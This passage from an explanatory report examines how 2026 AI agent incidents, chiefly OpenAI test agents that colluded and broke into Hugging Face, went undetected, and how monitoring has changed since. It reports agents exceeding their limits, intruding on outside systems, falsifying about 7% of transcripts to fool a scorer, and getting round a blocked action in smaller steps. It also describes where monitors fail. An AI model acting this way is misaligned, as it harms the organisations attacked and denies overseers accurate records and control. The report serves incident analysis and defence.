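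OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning now page staff about severe alerts at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. A rule like this would have paused the tests on 19 July by about 12:35, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. Pausing a test is also much less disruptive than suspending an agent that serves customers, so even a fairly weak alert can justify it.

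### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face found the same agents with behavioural analytics. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a staged review pipeline that looks for anomalies in security data, then uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise. The pipeline flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals, none of which exposed it alone.

The agents were also very active, which made them easier to detect than a thief who makes a few calls a day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists daily action counts for the operation, the highest being 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, or about one action every 11 seconds. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access.

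At Saturday's rate, the agents could have taken about 320 more actions if an alert had gone unread for an hour. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a weekend alert may have gone unread for too long, but the company does not say so. The case shows that anomaly detection can catch a large, fast intrusion, but the company gives no false positive rate for the pipeline, so it is unclear how many harmless events it flags.

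Hugging Face then tried to use language models to analyse the attack log, but commercial providers' content filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

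### Records nobody read

OpenAI already had much of the evidence it needed, because its models write out their reasoning before they act and its records included this text. But it had concentrated its automated monitoring of reasoning on employees' coding work, and research tests had much less coverage.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concentrates on 7 to 13 July, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents made little effort to hide this in their reasoning, where one wrote, "We've found other agents!"

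People could not have read all this as it arrived, so software had to do the first reading. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, as well as the messages, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and gives no false-alarm rate, and METR's remit did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report. A page also might not have been enough, since on-call staff did not act on one on 27 June.

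The Medicare case is a clearer example of unread records. The model obtained the statistics on 18 June (19 June in Australia), and OpenAI found the access while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled on 23 November, reports that OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks after the access.

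OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the Australian government. A better detector would have shortened the first eight weeks, but not this later delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he apologised and said it was better to inform people even with partial information.

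OpenAI emailed the warning to a publicly available address on 10 September, and Information Age reports that nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. A phone call to a named security contact would have avoided that delay, but the two organisations would have needed to exchange contact details beforehand.

Searching old records after an incident is slow and expensive. OpenAI's models are reviewing around 50 petabytes of data to find other incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. By October, OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, Information Age reports. The review of testing goes back to November 2025, so some of these organisations may have learned of an incident many months after it happened.

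### Missing and altered records

Hugging Face had to rely partly on the intruders' own records. Its technical timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions that its investigators reconstructed from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, an outside service where the agents had been running programs. The count is a minimum, because any action missing from those logs could also be missing from the timeline.

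Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also read some operational data about search queries. The finding that they accessed no other customer content is only as reliable as the logs of the systems that hold it.

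METR says its datasets also lack a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity, though it is unclear whether OpenAI never recorded this material or investigators failed to find it among so many records.

Some entries were also false. METR found that agents had successfully falsified about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the log accurately recorded what an agent appeared to do while the computer did something else.

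A hash chain would not expose an entry that was false from the start. Investigators can catch such an entry by comparing it with an independent record, such as the log of the service that received the agent's request.

### Behaviour that looked normal

OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, so it is hard to tell whether they dismissed a clear warning or saw nothing abnormal. Scanning a network is ordinary behaviour for an agent in a hacking test, so they may have thought the detector had flagged normal activity.

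A baseline for the agents' role could have encouraged the same mistake, since hacking agents scan networks all the time. The scan's target was a better sign of trouble. If a fixed rule had allowed each agent to contact only its practice target and a short list of approved services, the agents would have broken it as soon as they scanned the research network.

Kwon agreed that the Medicare portal breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age. This could mean that the portal kept no useful log, that nobody read the log, or that the model's requests looked like an ordinary visitor's. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and Kwon's answer does not establish which one applies. He described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", which is little help in judging whether an anomaly detector would have flagged it.

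The dates of Anthropic's breaches also don't explain the delay. An April breach disclosed on 30 July might have gone unnoticed for three months, or Anthropic might have found it earlier and spent the time investigating. A check for the reported misconfiguration would not depend on recognising strange behaviour. Before each run, a developer can have a simple program try to reach an outside address from the test network, and cancel the run if it succeeds.

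PocketOS is different because people soon notice when a production database is deleted, as the software that depends on it stops working. Monitoring could have prevented the loss only by holding the command before it ran. But a deletion can be a valid command from an authorised account, and developers delete databases for good reasons. The more dependable protections are to keep production credentials away from coding agents, require approval for deletions, and store backups where the agent can't delete them.

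Outsiders can rarely choose between such explanations without a company's internal records. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading companies did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

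### Monitoring the whole sequence of actions

On 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own tests, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model kept trying when earlier models would have given up, and it sometimes acted outside its limits. In one case, its user had told it to post results only to Slack, but it also submitted them to a public GitHub project. OpenAI paused access to the model.

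Checks on single actions were not enough. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's first attempt at an action, and the model then achieved the same result in a series of steps. OpenAI uses the case to show that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The model had explained what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole session would have had strong evidence of it.

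OpenAI therefore added a monitor that works on the sequence:

1. As the agent works, the monitor reviews the growing record of its session.
2. It looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit set by the user or a safety boundary.
3. If it finds them, it can pause the session and alert the user.
4. The user inspects the record and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI's monitor, unlike the shop's history rules, is meant to recognise harmful combinations of actions that nobody has listed. It can therefore catch more than those rules, but it will sometimes be wrong. It can also intervene before the session ends, unlike the detectors Zavrak tested.

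To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It published no numbers, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always attempt the same action again. OpenAI had also retrained the model to follow instructions better over long sessions, so any safer session after the change may not be due to the monitor.

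A severity rating based on the damage done can make a missed warning look less important than it was, as two of the low-severity misses show. In one, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines, with no good reason to do so. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. Both did little harm, yet a security team that saw the same actions from an unknown program would probably investigate at once.

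OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. This is mildly encouraging, but a circumvention that got past the monitor might have gone unnoticed. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt users less often. OpenAI does not report how many interruptions were false alarms before or after those adjustments.

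The design also depends on a user who can respond to the alert. An employee who has asked for help with a project can examine a paused session, but nobody watches each agent in a test that launches tens of thousands of them. Alerts from such a test have to go to a security team, which may not know what the agents were supposed to be doing. A monitor that reads one session at a time could also miss a plan that hundreds of agents have divided among themselves.

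When the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had already restored access to its long-horizon model with the new monitor in place, but no comparable monitor was covering the hacking tests.
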